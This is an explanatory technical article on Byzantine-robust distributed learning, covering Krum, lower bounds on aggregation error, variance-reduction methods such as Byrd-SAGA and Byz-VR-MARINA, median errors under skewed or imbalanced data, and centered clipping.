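In high dimensions, even a single attacker has an advantage. A malicious vector at distance r from the true gradient g has an expected squared distance of σ² + r² from an honest message, compared with 2σ² between two honest messages. If r is less than σ, the malicious vector is closer to the honest messages than they are to each other. When a model has many parameters with largely independent noise, individual distances differ little from these averages, so Krum tends to select the malicious vector. If σ is greater than ‖g‖, the attacker can reverse the update by sending such a vector. This may be why 5% of corrupt workers were enough to damage Krum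 in the experiment by Baruch and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues also prove that Krum's average output can point against the gradient. Their proof requires the honest messages to be far apart compared with the length of their average, which Krum's noise condition rules out. Their claim that the attacks work even when the assumptions of earlier papers hold is therefore false for Krum.

### Two explanations for the same messages

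A better aggregation rule can't solve the problem entirely, because the same messages can have two explanations. Suppose a server has many workers and knows that at most a fifth of them are Byzantine and that honest messages have a variance of at most σ². In one round, 80% of the workers send 0 and 20% send 2.5σ. The server cannot tell which of these cases it is in:

- **No attackers.** Every worker is honest and sends 0 with probability 0.8 and 2.5σ with probability 0.2. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (2.5σ)² = σ², and the honest mean is 0.5σ.
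- **A fifth are attackers.** All honest workers send 0 and all attackers send 2.5σ. The honest mean is 0.

Any rule must give the same output in both cases. The honest means are 0.5σ apart, so the output is at least 0.25σ away from one of them. The median returns 0, which is correct if there are attackers and off by 0.5σ if there are none (a kind of failure that researchers began studying separately in 2020). The plain average returns 0.5σ, so it is off by 0.5σ only if there are attackers. Adding workers doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

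With a finite number of workers, attackers cannot always match the honest workers' messages exactly. If 100 honest workers draw their messages at random, at most 20 of them send 2.5σ in about 56% of rounds. In those rounds, attackers who make up a fifth of the workers can reproduce the messages exactly.

Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound for every aggregation rule in a single round. In the worst case, the expected squared error is at least of order δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. For independent messages with the same mean, ρ² is 2σ², so the bound is of order δσ². The theorem states the bound as δρ², but the squared distance between the two means in the proof is only δρ²/4, so the proof establishes only the order. If half or more of the workers are Byzantine, the worst-case error is unbounded.

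The bound applies to the worst noise distribution with a given variance, so the error can be smaller when more is known about the noise. For Gaussian noise and a small δ, the median shifts by about 1.25δσ, a squared error of about 1.6δ²σ². With one attacker in a hundred, this is 0.00016σ², whereas the two-valued noise in the example gives a squared error of at least 0.0025σ² in one of the two cases.

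### Errors that remain after many rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that if a method ignores which worker sent which message, running it longer doesn't remove the error. Formally, shuffling the messages among the workers in every round doesn't change such a method's result. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property, as does a server that stores every past message but not its sender.

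For any such method, there is a problem on which the loss after T rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[F(x_T)] - F(x^*) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where x* is the optimum and c is a positive constant that does not depend on T. The strong convexity constant μ measures the minimum curvature of the loss. At a distance r from the optimum, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least μr²/2.

In the proof, the same two explanations are possible in every round. Using the earlier numbers, suppose workers send μx with probability 0.8 and μx − 2.5σ with probability 0.2. If all the workers are honest, the mean gradient is μx − 0.5σ and the optimum is at 0.5σ/μ. If those sending μx − 2.5σ are attackers, the optimum is at 0. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.25σ/μ, where the loss exceeds its minimum by σ²/(32μ) in both cases. With σ = 1, the excess is about 0.03 for μ = 1 and 0.3 for μ = 0.1.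 The error is larger for the flatter loss because the same change in the gradient moves its optimum farther.

The two lower bounds rest on these assumptions:

- Honest workers draw independent stochastic gradients of the same loss. The gradients are correct on average and have a variance of at most σ², so the data difference is zero. The single-round bound needs only independent, identically distributed honest messages with a limited expected squared distance between them.
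- At most δn workers are Byzantine, and they see the honest messages, as in the usual threat model.
- For the bound over many rounds, the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and strongly convex. The same workers are Byzantine throughout.
- The bound over many rounds also requires δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T).

Most of these conditions favour the server, which makes the lower bounds stronger. The error remains even if all workers have the same data distribution and the loss has a single minimum. Methods that use each worker's history can avoid the second bound.

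The condition on δn ensures that, with probability at least one half, there are enough attackers to imitate honest noise in every round. The proof gives the large value a probability of δ/6, which is lower than in the example. The number of Byzantine workers required grows slowly with the number of rounds, from at least 32 for 1,000 rounds to at least 60 for a million. The error bound doesn't shrink as training continues.

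Typical experiments with 25 workers are therefore too small for the theorem to apply. Even so, when Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack by Baruch and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers among 25 workers, every robust rule they tested lost significant accuracy unless it used information from earlier rounds. The theorem also shows only that an error of this size occurs on some problem, so a particular training run may have a smaller one. Both bounds are proportional to σ², so larger batches lower them.

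## Correcting gradients with stored ones, from 2019

Larger batches lower the sampling noise σ², but they require more computation from the workers in every round. In 2019 Wu and colleagues proposed Byrd-SAGA, which requires less. In each round, a worker computes the gradient of a single data point and cancels most of the noise with gradients it stored earlier. The correction comes from SAGA, a 2014 method for speeding up training when there are no attackers. "Byrd" stands for "Byzantine attack resilient distributed".

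### How a worker corrects its gradient

Each honest worker has J data points and keeps a table with one gradient for each of them. It fills the table before training by computing all J gradients at the initial parameters. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers.
2. Each honest worker draws one of its data points at random and computes that point's gradient at x.
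3. The worker subtracts the gradient stored for the same point, adds the average of the whole table and sends the result to the server.
4. The worker puts the new gradient in the table and adjusts the table's average by 1/J of the change.
5. The server takes the geometric median of all messages and moves the parameters against it by a fixed step size.

Let ℓⱼ be the loss on data point j, and let φⱼ be the parameters at which the worker last computed that point's gradient. A worker that draws point j sends

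$$m = \nabla \ell_j(x) - \nabla \ell_j(\phi_j) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}\nabla \ell_k(\phi_k)$$

Averaged over all possible draws, the second and third terms cancel. The message therefore still equals the worker's full gradient on average.

The earlier data set with gradients of 4, 8, 11 and 17 illustrates the correction. Suppose these are the values at x = 10 of four gradients x − 6, x − 2, x + 1 and x + 7. The full gradient is then x, and the optimum is at 0. Even there, the four points have gradients of −6, −2, 1 and 7, so σ² is still 22.5. Now suppose training has reached x = 0.2, and the worker last drew the four points at x = 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

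| Data point | New gradient | Stored gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.8 | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the worker draws point 4, it sends 7.2 − 7.4 + 0.7 = 0.5. The true gradient is 0.2, so the error is 0.3 instead of 7. Over all four points, the variance falls from 22.5 to 0.05 and the variance-norm ratio from about 560 to 1.25.

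In general, the noise of a corrected gradient is at most

$$L^2 \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lVert x-\phi_j\rVert^2$$

where L limits how fast the gradient of any data point can change. As training settles down, the current parameters and the stored ones move closer together, and the noise shrinks with them. The noise of a fixed-size batch doesn't shrink in this way. The correction can also backfire when the parameters have just moved a long way. If the worker had last drawn its four points at 0, 10, 20 and 30, the corrected gradients would have a variance of 125.

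The data difference ζ² remains because each worker's corrected gradient is centred on the full gradient of its own data. Researchers later combined SAGA with resampling, which mixes messages from several workers, to reduce this difference as well.

### Why the geometric median's error follows the noise

The bound C²(σ² + ζ²) on the geometric median's squared error has a short proof. Let y be the geometric median of the messages mᵢ and let g be the average of the honest workers' full gradients. By the triangle inequality, an honest message is at least ‖y − g‖ − ‖mᵢ − g‖ away from y, and a malicious one at least ‖mᵢ − g‖ − ‖y − g‖. Adding these up gives a lower bound on the sum of distances from y to all n messages. The sum also has an upper bound. Since y minimises it, it can't exceed the sum of distances from g. The distances of the malicious messages from g appear in both bounds and cancel,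 which leaves

$$(n-2f)\,\lVert y-g\rVert \;\le\; 2\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert m_i-g\rVert$$

Dividing by n − 2f shows that the distance from y to g is at most C times the average distance from the honest messages to g, where C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ). The square of this average is at most the average of the squared distances, which has expectation σ² + ζ², and the bound follows.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 attackers among 70 workers, which makes C 10/3 and C² about 11. The bound therefore allows an error of 3.3σ when all workers have the same data. The real error is usually much smaller. In the five-worker example with honest values 4, 8, 11 and 17, the bound is 10.7, but the median is off by 2.

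For a model with many parameters and largely independent noise, a balance of forces gives a better estimate of how far attackers can shift the geometric median. At the median, the unit vectors pointing towards the messages sum to zero, so 20 attackers who send the same distant vector pull with a combined force of 20. If the median is a distance s from the honest average, each of the 50 honest messages pulls it back with a force of s/√(s² + σ²). These forces balance at s = 0.44σ, so the attackers can reverse the update whenever the honest average is shorter than 0.44σ. This shift is about an eighth of the bound and, like the bound, is proportional to σ, so reducing σ tenfold makes the attack ten times weaker.

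### Two guarantees compared

Wu and colleagues prove convergence both for Byrd-SAGA and for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without the correction, using the geometric median in each case. The loss must be strongly convex with constant μ, and its gradient must change at a limited rate. After many rounds, the expected squared distance from the optimum is at most

$$\frac{10\,C^2\zeta^2}{\mu^2}\ \text{ for Byrd-SAGA}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\,C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{\mu^2}\ \text{ for plain SGD}$$

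The first bound no longer includes the sampling noise, but the constant in front of ζ² has grown from 4 to 10. Byrd-SAGA therefore has the better guarantee only if σ² is greater than 1.5ζ². This is almost always true when an operator divides a data set among workers at random, because ζ² is then only about σ²/J. With 1,000 points per worker, the bound for Byrd-SAGA is then about 400 times smaller. If the workers hold very different data, σ² can be less than 1.5ζ², and plain SGD has the better guarantee.

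The larger constant comes from the proof for Byrd-SAGA, which also has to account for how outdated the table is. This introduces a factor of 5/4 in one inequality and halves the guaranteed speed of convergence, which doubles the error bound. The proof gives no reason to think that corrected gradients actually do worse than plain ones when ζ² is large.

If all honest workers have the same data, ζ² is zero and Byrd-SAGA converges to the exact optimum even under attack. This doesn't contradict Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for methods that ignore who sent which message, because that bound applies to workers whose gradients keep a variance of σ² throughout training, which lets attackers imitate honest noise in every round. With a finite data set and a table of stored gradients, the honest messages eventually become nearly identical, so attackers have little noise to imitate.

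The formula for the remaining error depends on both ζ² and the number of Byzantine workers, although Wu and colleagues write in their conclusion that the number of Byzantine workers alone determines the error. Without attackers, C is 2 and the bound is 40ζ²/μ² rather than zero.

### The permitted step size

The guarantee for Byrd-SAGA requires a very small step size:

$$\gamma \;\le\; \frac{\mu}{4\sqrt5\,J^2\,C\,L^2}$$

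Byrd-SAGA's step-size limit shrinks with the square of J, the number of data points per worker. For plain SGD, the limit is μ/(2L²) regardless of data set size. If J is 1,000, L/μ is 10 and 20 of 70 workers are attackers, plain SGD at its largest permitted step size needs about 200 rounds to reduce the initial squared error by a factor of 2.7, while Byrd-SAGA at its own limit needs about six billion.

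Most of this is an artifact of the proof. Each round, a worker refreshes one of its J table entries, which reduces the average staleness by a fraction 1/J, while the movement of the parameters increases it. Wu and colleagues separate the two effects with an inequality that has a free constant, which they set to 1/J. This cancels nearly all of the reduction and leaves only 1/J². Setting the constant to 1/(2J) leaves a reduction of about 1/(2J), and the rest of the proof then works with a step size proportional to 1/J. In the example, this lowers the number of rounds from six billion to about ten million.

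The experiments used far larger steps than either version permits. On the IJCNN1 data set, the theorem's limit is at most 0.0000034, but Byrd-SAGA used a step size of 0.02. The good results below therefore don't test the theorem's convergence guarantee.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues used 50 honest workers and 20 Byzantine ones. They compared plain SGD, SGD with batches of 50 points, and SAGA, each with the plain average and with the geometric median. The attackers tried three strategies:

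- **Gaussian:** the honest average plus random noise with a variance of 30.
- **Sign-flipping:** −3 times the honest average.
- **Zero-gradient:** a vector that makes all 70 messages sum to zero, which here is −2.5 times the honest average.

Near an optimum, the sign-flipping and zero-gradient vectors are short compared with the spread of single-point gradients, so they resemble the vectors in the attack of Xie and colleagues. The tests did not include the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

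For logistic regression on IJCNN1, which has 49,990 data points, the variance of the honest messages was of order 10⁻¹ with plain SGD, 10⁻² with batches of 50 and 10⁻³ with SAGA. When the server used the geometric median, the final loss under attack was also highest with plain SGD and lowest with SAGA, even though each SAGA worker computed one gradient per round instead of 50. On COVTYPE, with 581,012 points, SAGA and mini-batch SGD had similar variances and reached similar losses, but SAGA did so faster because it could use a step size twice as large.

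In another test, every honest worker held all of IJCNN1, so ζ² was zero and σ² was unchanged. Byrd-SAGA's error vanished, as expected from the theorem, while plain SGD and SGD with batches of 50 kept their earlier errors. This is the clearest evidence that noise explains the errors, because all three methods had the same attackers, data and aggregation rule. Each worker held 50 times as many points as before and the step sizes were 50 times smaller, which fits a step-size limit proportional to 1/J better than one proportional to 1/J².

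Wu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Average: SGD | Average: batches | Average: SAGA | Median: SGD | Median: batches | Median: SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 98.6 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian | 36.3 | 36.3 | 14.5 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Sign-flipping | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
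| Zero-gradient | 9.94 | 9.89 | 9.88 | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

With the plain average, the zero-gradient attack freezes the network at its initial parameters, which classify about 10% of the digits correctly by chance. Sign-flipping pushes accuracy below chance because it reverses the average. Fifty honest vectors and twenty of −3 times their average sum to −10 times the average, so the server raises the loss in every round. Plain SGD with the geometric median also ends at 0.03%, as expected if the attackers shift the median by 0.44σ and the gradient is shorter than that. Batches of 50 reduce σ by a factor of seven, and accuracy rises to 90.3%.

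With the geometric median, batches beat SAGA in three of the four rows, and SAGA is ahead under the zero-gradient attack. Every method runs for the same number of rounds, but batches use far more computation. With 1,200 images per worker, 15,000 rounds amount to 625 passes over the data for batches of 50 and about 13 for SAGA. The comparison is therefore fair, and favours batches, if communication is the bottleneck, but it understates SAGA's advantage if computing time is. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because a neural network's loss is not convex.

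For logistic regression, Wu and colleagues also combined SAGA with other aggregation rules. The geometric median did best against Gaussian attacks, but Krum did best against sign-flipping and zero-gradient attacks. Krum benefits directly from less noise in each message, because it outputs a single message instead of combining several. However, Krum had the advantage of being given the exact number of attackers.

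### Occasional full gradients

Byrd-SAGA converges slowly in theory even without attackers. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the aggregation rule. The standard analysis of SAGA assumes that the server's estimate is correct on average, but all known robust rules give biased estimates. Replacing the geometric median with another known robust rule therefore wouldn't help.

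Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, uses a different correction that needs no table. The server keeps its last aggregate, gₜ, and tosses a coin for all workers in each round. With a small probability p, every honest worker computes the full gradient on its data and sends it. Otherwise the worker draws a batch, computes its gradient at both the new and the previous parameters, and sends the difference. The server adds gₜ to each difference before aggregating. An honest worker thus contributes

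$$m_i = \begin{cases}\nabla F_i(x_{t+1}) & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] g_t + \nabla F_i^{\text{batch}}(x_{t+1}) - \nabla F_i^{\text{batch}}(x_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The difference between two gradients on the same batch has variance at most a constant times ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖²/b, so it has little noise when the parameters have barely moved. Adding gₜ doesn't increase the spread, since every worker adds the same vector. The standard proof for such methods contains a negative term proportional to ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖², which can absorb the extra error from robust aggregation. The bias that hampers the analysis of SAGA therefore does little harm here.

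Byz-VR-MARINA also needs a stronger aggregation guarantee than C²(σ² + ζ²), which doesn't vanish when there are no attackers. Gorbunov and colleagues require the expected squared error to be at most cδ times the mean squared distance between honest messages, where c is a constant. This bound has the same order as the lower bound for a single round. Krum and the two medians don't meet the requirement alone, but they do if the server first averages the messages in small random groups. For the coordinate-wise median, c can then grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

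The guaranteed speed-up is large. For workers with the same data, Gorbunov and colleagues give these orders for the number of rounds, leaving out numerical constants, logarithms and the smoothness of the loss:

$$\frac{J^2}{b^2(1-2\delta)\mu^2}\ \text{ for Byrd-SAGA},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\delta J^2}{b^3}+\frac{J}{b^2n}}\right)+\frac{J}{b}\ \text{ for Byz-VR-MARINA}$$

With 70 workers holding 1,000 data points each, a tenth of the workers Byzantine, batches of 10, μ = 0.01 and c = 1, this gives 125 million for Byrd-SAGA and 1,200 for Byz-VR-MARINA. A better choice of constant in the analysis of Byrd-SAGA would reduce its J² to J and narrow this gap by a factor of about 100. The remaining factor of about 1,000 is still a considerable improvement. The theory of Byz-VR-MARINA also covers nonconvex losses, which the theory of Byrd-SAGA doesn't.

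Correcting gradients this way makes training more sensitive to differences between workers' data. For general losses, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is at most 24cδζ²/p plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The factor 1/p arises because each aggregate builds on the previous one, so an error can persist until the next round with full gradients. With 1,000 points per worker and batches of 32, choosing p = 32/1,000 makes this factor about 31. Gorbunov and colleagues list the corresponding error for a momentum method as order cδζ², without the factor. When workers' data differ a lot, removing the sampling noise this way may therefore do more harm than good.

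Gorbunov and colleagues included both attacks from 2019 in their experiments. They trained logistic regression on the a9a data set with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, each holding all the data. Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact optimum at a steady exponential rate under all five conditions tested, but neither plain SGD nor worker momentum did.

The advantage became less clear when the data were split among 15 honest workers and five others attacked. Byz-VR-MARINA did best without an attack and against the attacks of Baruch et al. and Xie et al. Worker momentum did best when attackers flipped labels or reversed the sign of their updates. The data were shuffled before the split, so the workers' data differed only by chance, although the paper calls this setting heterogeneous, and the experiment provides little evidence about the 1/p factor.

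Gorbunov and colleagues tested a related correction called SVRG instead of Byrd-SAGA because of Byrd-SAGA's memory needs. SVRG compares each new gradient with one at a fixed reference point. With a non-convex penalty added to the loss, Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact solution, while the SVRG method stopped some distance away. This doesn't contradict the result of Wu and colleagues for workers with identical data, because Wu and colleagues used a strongly convex loss and Byrd-SAGA's own correction. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, later developed a full method based on SVRG.

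### Networks without a server

Some systems have no central server. Each worker trains its own copy of the model and exchanges parameters with its neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, brought gradient correction to this setting. In each round, worker w updates its parameters by

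$$x_w \leftarrow x_w - \alpha\Big(g_w + \lambda\sum_{v\ \text{neighbour}}\operatorname{sign}(x_w - x_v)\Big)$$

where g_w is its corrected gradient, α is the step size and λ determines how strongly neighbours pull each other together. The function "sign" replaces every positive entry by 1 and every negative entry by −1. Whatever a malicious neighbour sends, it can move each parameter by at most αλ per round. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.005, two of the values used in the experiments, this is 0.00005.

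DRSA, an earlier method, uses the same update with uncorrected gradients. It converges quickly with a constant step size, but sampling noise then adds to the final error. A shrinking step size avoids this added error but slows convergence. Peng and colleagues prove that corrected gradients give both fast convergence and a final error with no σ² term. The upper limit on their step size shrinks only in proportion to 1/J.

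Attackers still cause an error of order

$$\lambda^2 d \sum_{w\ \text{honest}} B_w^2$$

where d is the number of parameters and B_w the number of Byzantine neighbours of worker w. Peng and colleagues show that every method of this type has an error of at least this order on some problem. Data difference enters through λ. The honest workers agree on the right model only if λ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with the size of their individual gradients at the common optimum. As with Byrd-SAGA, removing sampling noise leaves the error from data difference in place.

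The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and a linear classifier. Corrected gradients improved accuracy more clearly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, than on MNIST. Peng and colleagues measured much lower uncorrected noise on MNIST, so the correction had less to remove. When each worker held images of only one class, DRSA was nearly as accurate as the corrected methods. *Prox-DBRO-VR* (2023) also applies the SAGA and SVRG corrections in networks without a server.

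### Memory, full passes and finite data

The table in Byrd-SAGA needs J times as much memory as one gradient. The MNIST network has 39,760 parameters, so a worker with 1,200 images stores 47.7 million numbers, or about 190 megabytes at four bytes each. With ten million parameters and 1,000 data points, the table takes 40 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone. Linear models such as logistic regression need only one stored number per data point, because the gradient of a point's error is a multiple of its feature vector.

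SVRG and Byz-VR-MARINA don't store a table of gradients, but they require more computation. Peng and colleagues offer a SAGA version of their method for workers with enough memory and an SVRG version for the others. In each round of the SVRG version, a worker replaces its reference point with probability 1/J and, if it does, computes a full gradient at the new point. The following table compares the memory and computation needed for the MNIST network with 1,200 images per worker, assuming p = 50/1,200 for Byz-VR-MARINA.

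| Method | Extra numbers stored | Gradients per round, on average | Full passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 50 | none | 50 | none |
| SAGA | 47.7 million | 1 | one at the start |
| SVRG | 79,520 | 3 | every 1,200 rounds on average |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, batches of 50 | 39,760 | about 146 | every 24 rounds on average |

The workload varies between rounds, which the averages don't show. In a round with full gradients, every worker has to process all of its data before the server can continue, so the server must wait for the slowest device. In federated learning, many phones will also be offline in that round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* extends Byz-VR-MARINA to rounds in which only some workers take part. The extended method caps the length of the gradient differences that workers send. This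 has little effect on honest workers, because their differences are small when the parameters have barely moved, and it limits the damage if attackers happen to form a majority in one round. The thesis also includes an analysis that does not require full gradients.

The need for a finite data set is harder to avoid. A stored gradient is useful only if the worker will draw the same data point again, and the worker can compute a full gradient only if the data set is finite. A sensor that constantly records new data meets neither condition. An image classifier also fails to meet them if the software randomly crops or recolours each picture every time it is used, since the worker then never uses exactly the same picture twice.

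Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, object that Byz-VR-MARINA occasionally needs full gradients and uncompressed messages. They also classify it as limited to finite data sets, along with BROADCAST, a version of SAGA with compressed messages. Their method uses two layers of momentum instead. Karimireddy and colleagues had already combined momentum-based variance reduction with robust aggregation in 2021. That approach also works on a stream of fresh data, because each worker only has to store a running average of its past gradients.

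## Errors of the median and Krum without an attacker, 2020

Wu and colleagues' error bound for the geometric median stays positive even when no worker is Byzantine, and a sharper proof couldn't reduce it to zero. In a paper first released in December 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues gave three examples in which robust rules miss the honest average even though every worker is honest and draws data from the same distribution. The size of the error depends on the shape of the noise as well as its variance σ².

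### Messages of plus or minus one

In the simplest example, each of an odd number of workers sends 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0 and σ² is 1. The average of 25 messages is typically about 0.2 away from 0, and the average of 2,501 messages about 0.02. The median is always 1 or −1, because one of the two values has a majority. Krum also outputs 1 or −1, because it returns one of the workers' messages, so both rules are off by 1 however many workers take part. Karimireddy and colleagues list Bulyan with these two rules, but it averages several values, which include both 1s and −1s if the server sets it up for only a few attackers.

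Over many rounds these errors tend to cancel, because the median is 1 as often as it is −1. The server then trains with as much noise as if it had only one worker. The errors no longer cancel if one value is slightly more likely. Suppose workers send 1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, so the true gradient is 0.1. The median then averages 0.39 with 25 workers and almost exactly 1 with 1,001. The error grows with the number of workers because the more likely value wins the majority more reliably.

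Larger batches reduce the median's error. If the two values are again equally likely, and each worker sends the average of three draws, that average is −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1, and each middle value is three times as likely as each outer one. With many workers, the median is ⅓ or −⅓. For any odd batch size b, the typical error falls from 1 to 1/b, while the noise in each message falls only to 1/√b. (With an even b, a worker's average can be exactly 0, and the median usually is.) The median's error shrinks faster than the noise because an average of many draws is nearly Gaussian, and the mean and median of a Gaussian distribution are equal.

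### A skewed distribution in a training problem

Noise with a single peak can cause an error too. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density

$$p(z) = 3z^{-4} \quad \text{for } z \ge 1$$

Most values lie close to 1, but a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5, the variance is 0.75, and the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26.

This becomes a training problem if each worker draws a value z and uses the loss (x − z)²/2. The gradient of this loss is x − z, so the true gradient is x − 1.5 and the optimum is at 1.5. A server that averages the messages settles around 1.5, while one that takes the median settles where the median message is zero on average, a point that depends on the number of workers.

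| Workers | Average settles around | Median settles around |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.26 |

With many workers, skewed noise alone leaves the median 0.24 from the optimum, or 0.28σ. This is almost as large as the 0.32σ shift that attackers can cause under Gaussian noise when they make up a fifth of the workers. Batches again reduce the error. The mean and median of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation, so with batches of 100 and many workers the median ends up at most 0.087 from the optimum.

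Karimireddy and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. On some simple convex problems with bounded noise, ordinary distributed training converges, but training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum does not reach the optimum, even if no worker is Byzantine. The theorem covers "any number of workers", but this must exclude the case of one worker, where the server has nothing to aggregate.

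Krum's output in the skewed example depends on f, the number of attackers it is set to tolerate. If f is 0, Krum leaves out only the farthest message when it scores a candidate, and its output approaches 1.5 as workers are added. If f is 20% of the workers, Krum leaves out the upper tail and its output settles around 1.23, slightly farther from the optimum than the median is.

### Krum keeps the noise of one message

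Krum has another disadvantage that doesn't depend on skew. Averaging n honest messages reduces the squared error from σ² to σ²/n, but Krum returns one worker's message. When a model has many parameters with largely independent noise, every honest message is about σ away from the true gradient, and so is Krum's output. Krum's squared error is therefore about 25 times that of the average with 25 workers and about 100 times with 100 workers, because adding workers reduces only the average's error.

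*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) finds the same difference in convergence bounds. When very few workers are Byzantine, the bound after T rounds is of order σ/√(nT) for the trimmed mean and minimum-diameter averaging. For the two medians and a variant of Krum, it is of order σ√(n/T), which grows with the number of workers. The paper attributes this growth to the lack of an averaging step in these rules. The bound for the coordinate-wise median is too pessimistic when noise is well behaved. Under Gaussian noise, the median's squared error is about 1.57σ²/n, so it benefits from extra workers almost as much as the average does.

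### Rare classes in MNIST

The remaining example concerns imbalanced data. Gradients from images of the same class are much more similar than gradients from different classes. If one or two classes supply most of the images, their gradients form a large cluster, and a rule that selects a value near the middle of the messages treats gradients from the other classes as outliers.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 16 honest workers. They made each class half as frequent as the one before in both the training and test images, then shuffled the training images and divided them equally among the workers. Training ran for 800 rounds, with a batch size of 1 for each worker. On average, the 16 images in a round included eight from class 1, four from class 2, two from class 3, one from class 4 and one from the other six classes combined.

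With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped near 75%, which is the share of the first two classes in the imbalanced test set. The models had in effect learned two digits out of ten, and would score about 20% on a test set with classes of equal size.

A single parameter illustrates how the median suppresses a rare class. Classifiers usually have one parameter per class that raises the predicted probability p of that class for every image. The parameter's gradient is p − 1 for an image of the class and p for any other image. For class 3, which supplies an eighth of the images, the average gradient is zero when p = ⅛, the correct share. But the median gradient at that point is ⅛ unless at least half of the workers draw class 3. The server therefore lowers the parameter in almost every round, and p falls towards zero. This simplified calculation also applies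 to class 2, so it doesn't explain why the networks still learned that class.

The 75% limit did not affect the trimmed mean or centered clipping, a new rule that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in the same paper. This is limited evidence for the two rules. According to the listed settings, the trimmed mean cut a share of values equal to the share of Byzantine workers. That share was zero here, so the rule was the plain average. Centered clipping had a radius of 100, so it was also the plain average if no gradient was farther than that from the rule's starting point. The experiment does show that the median rules lose the rare classes.

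### When the error is small

Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, which can produce several clusters of gradients, and with imbalanced data or language tasks, where a few gradients tend to be very large.

When Wu and colleagues trained on MNIST without an attack, the geometric median was 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the average with batches of one image, but only 0.6 points less accurate with batches of 50. Larger batches may still be too small for a very rare class. In the imbalanced MNIST data, about one image in a thousand belongs to the rarest class, so most batches of 50 contain no images from it.

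### A definition that requires exactness without attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues trace these failures to the aims of classical robust statistics. Researchers there wanted estimators that tolerate a large share of corrupt values without giving an infinite result, and paid less attention to how accurate the result was. Their own definition of a robust rule covers both. Let m̄ be the average of the honest messages and m̂ the output of the rule. For every Byzantine share δ up to some limit δ_max, the rule has to satisfy

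$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat m - \bar m\rVert^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two independent honest messages. A good rule has a small c and a large δ_max. If δ is 0, the rule must return the exact average, which rules out the median and Krum. If all honest messages are identical, ρ is 0 and the output must again be exact. Byz-VR-MARINA requires the same guarantee, which has the best possible order for a single round.

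Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, list guarantees for the older rules in a similar form, bounding the squared error by a multiple of the mean squared distance of the honest messages from their average. With no attackers, the multiple is 4 for the two medians, 6 for Krum and 0 for the trimmed mean. The multiples for the medians and Krum may be loose, but the true values can't be much below 1, since the squared error and the mean squared distance are both about 1 in the example with messages of ±1. Because its multiple is 0, the trimmed mean of 2018 already had the property the new definition requires, provided the server trims nothing when there are no attackers.

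### How centered clipping works

Centered clipping starts from a guess v of the honest average, usually the server's output from the previous round. It shortens every message's deviation from v to at most a radius τ, averages the shortened deviations and adds the result to v:

$$v_{l+1} = v_l + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v_l)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v_l\rVert}\right)$$

In a small example, the noisy honest messages are 4, 8, 11 and 17, and the attacker sends −1000. The starting point is 9 and the clipping radius τ is 5. The deviations from the starting point are −5, −1, 2, 8 and −1009. Clipping changes them to −5, −1, 2, 5 and −5, which average −0.8, so the output is 8.2. The honest average is 10, and the plain average of all five messages is −192. Whatever the attacker sends, it contributes at most τ/n = 1 to each step.

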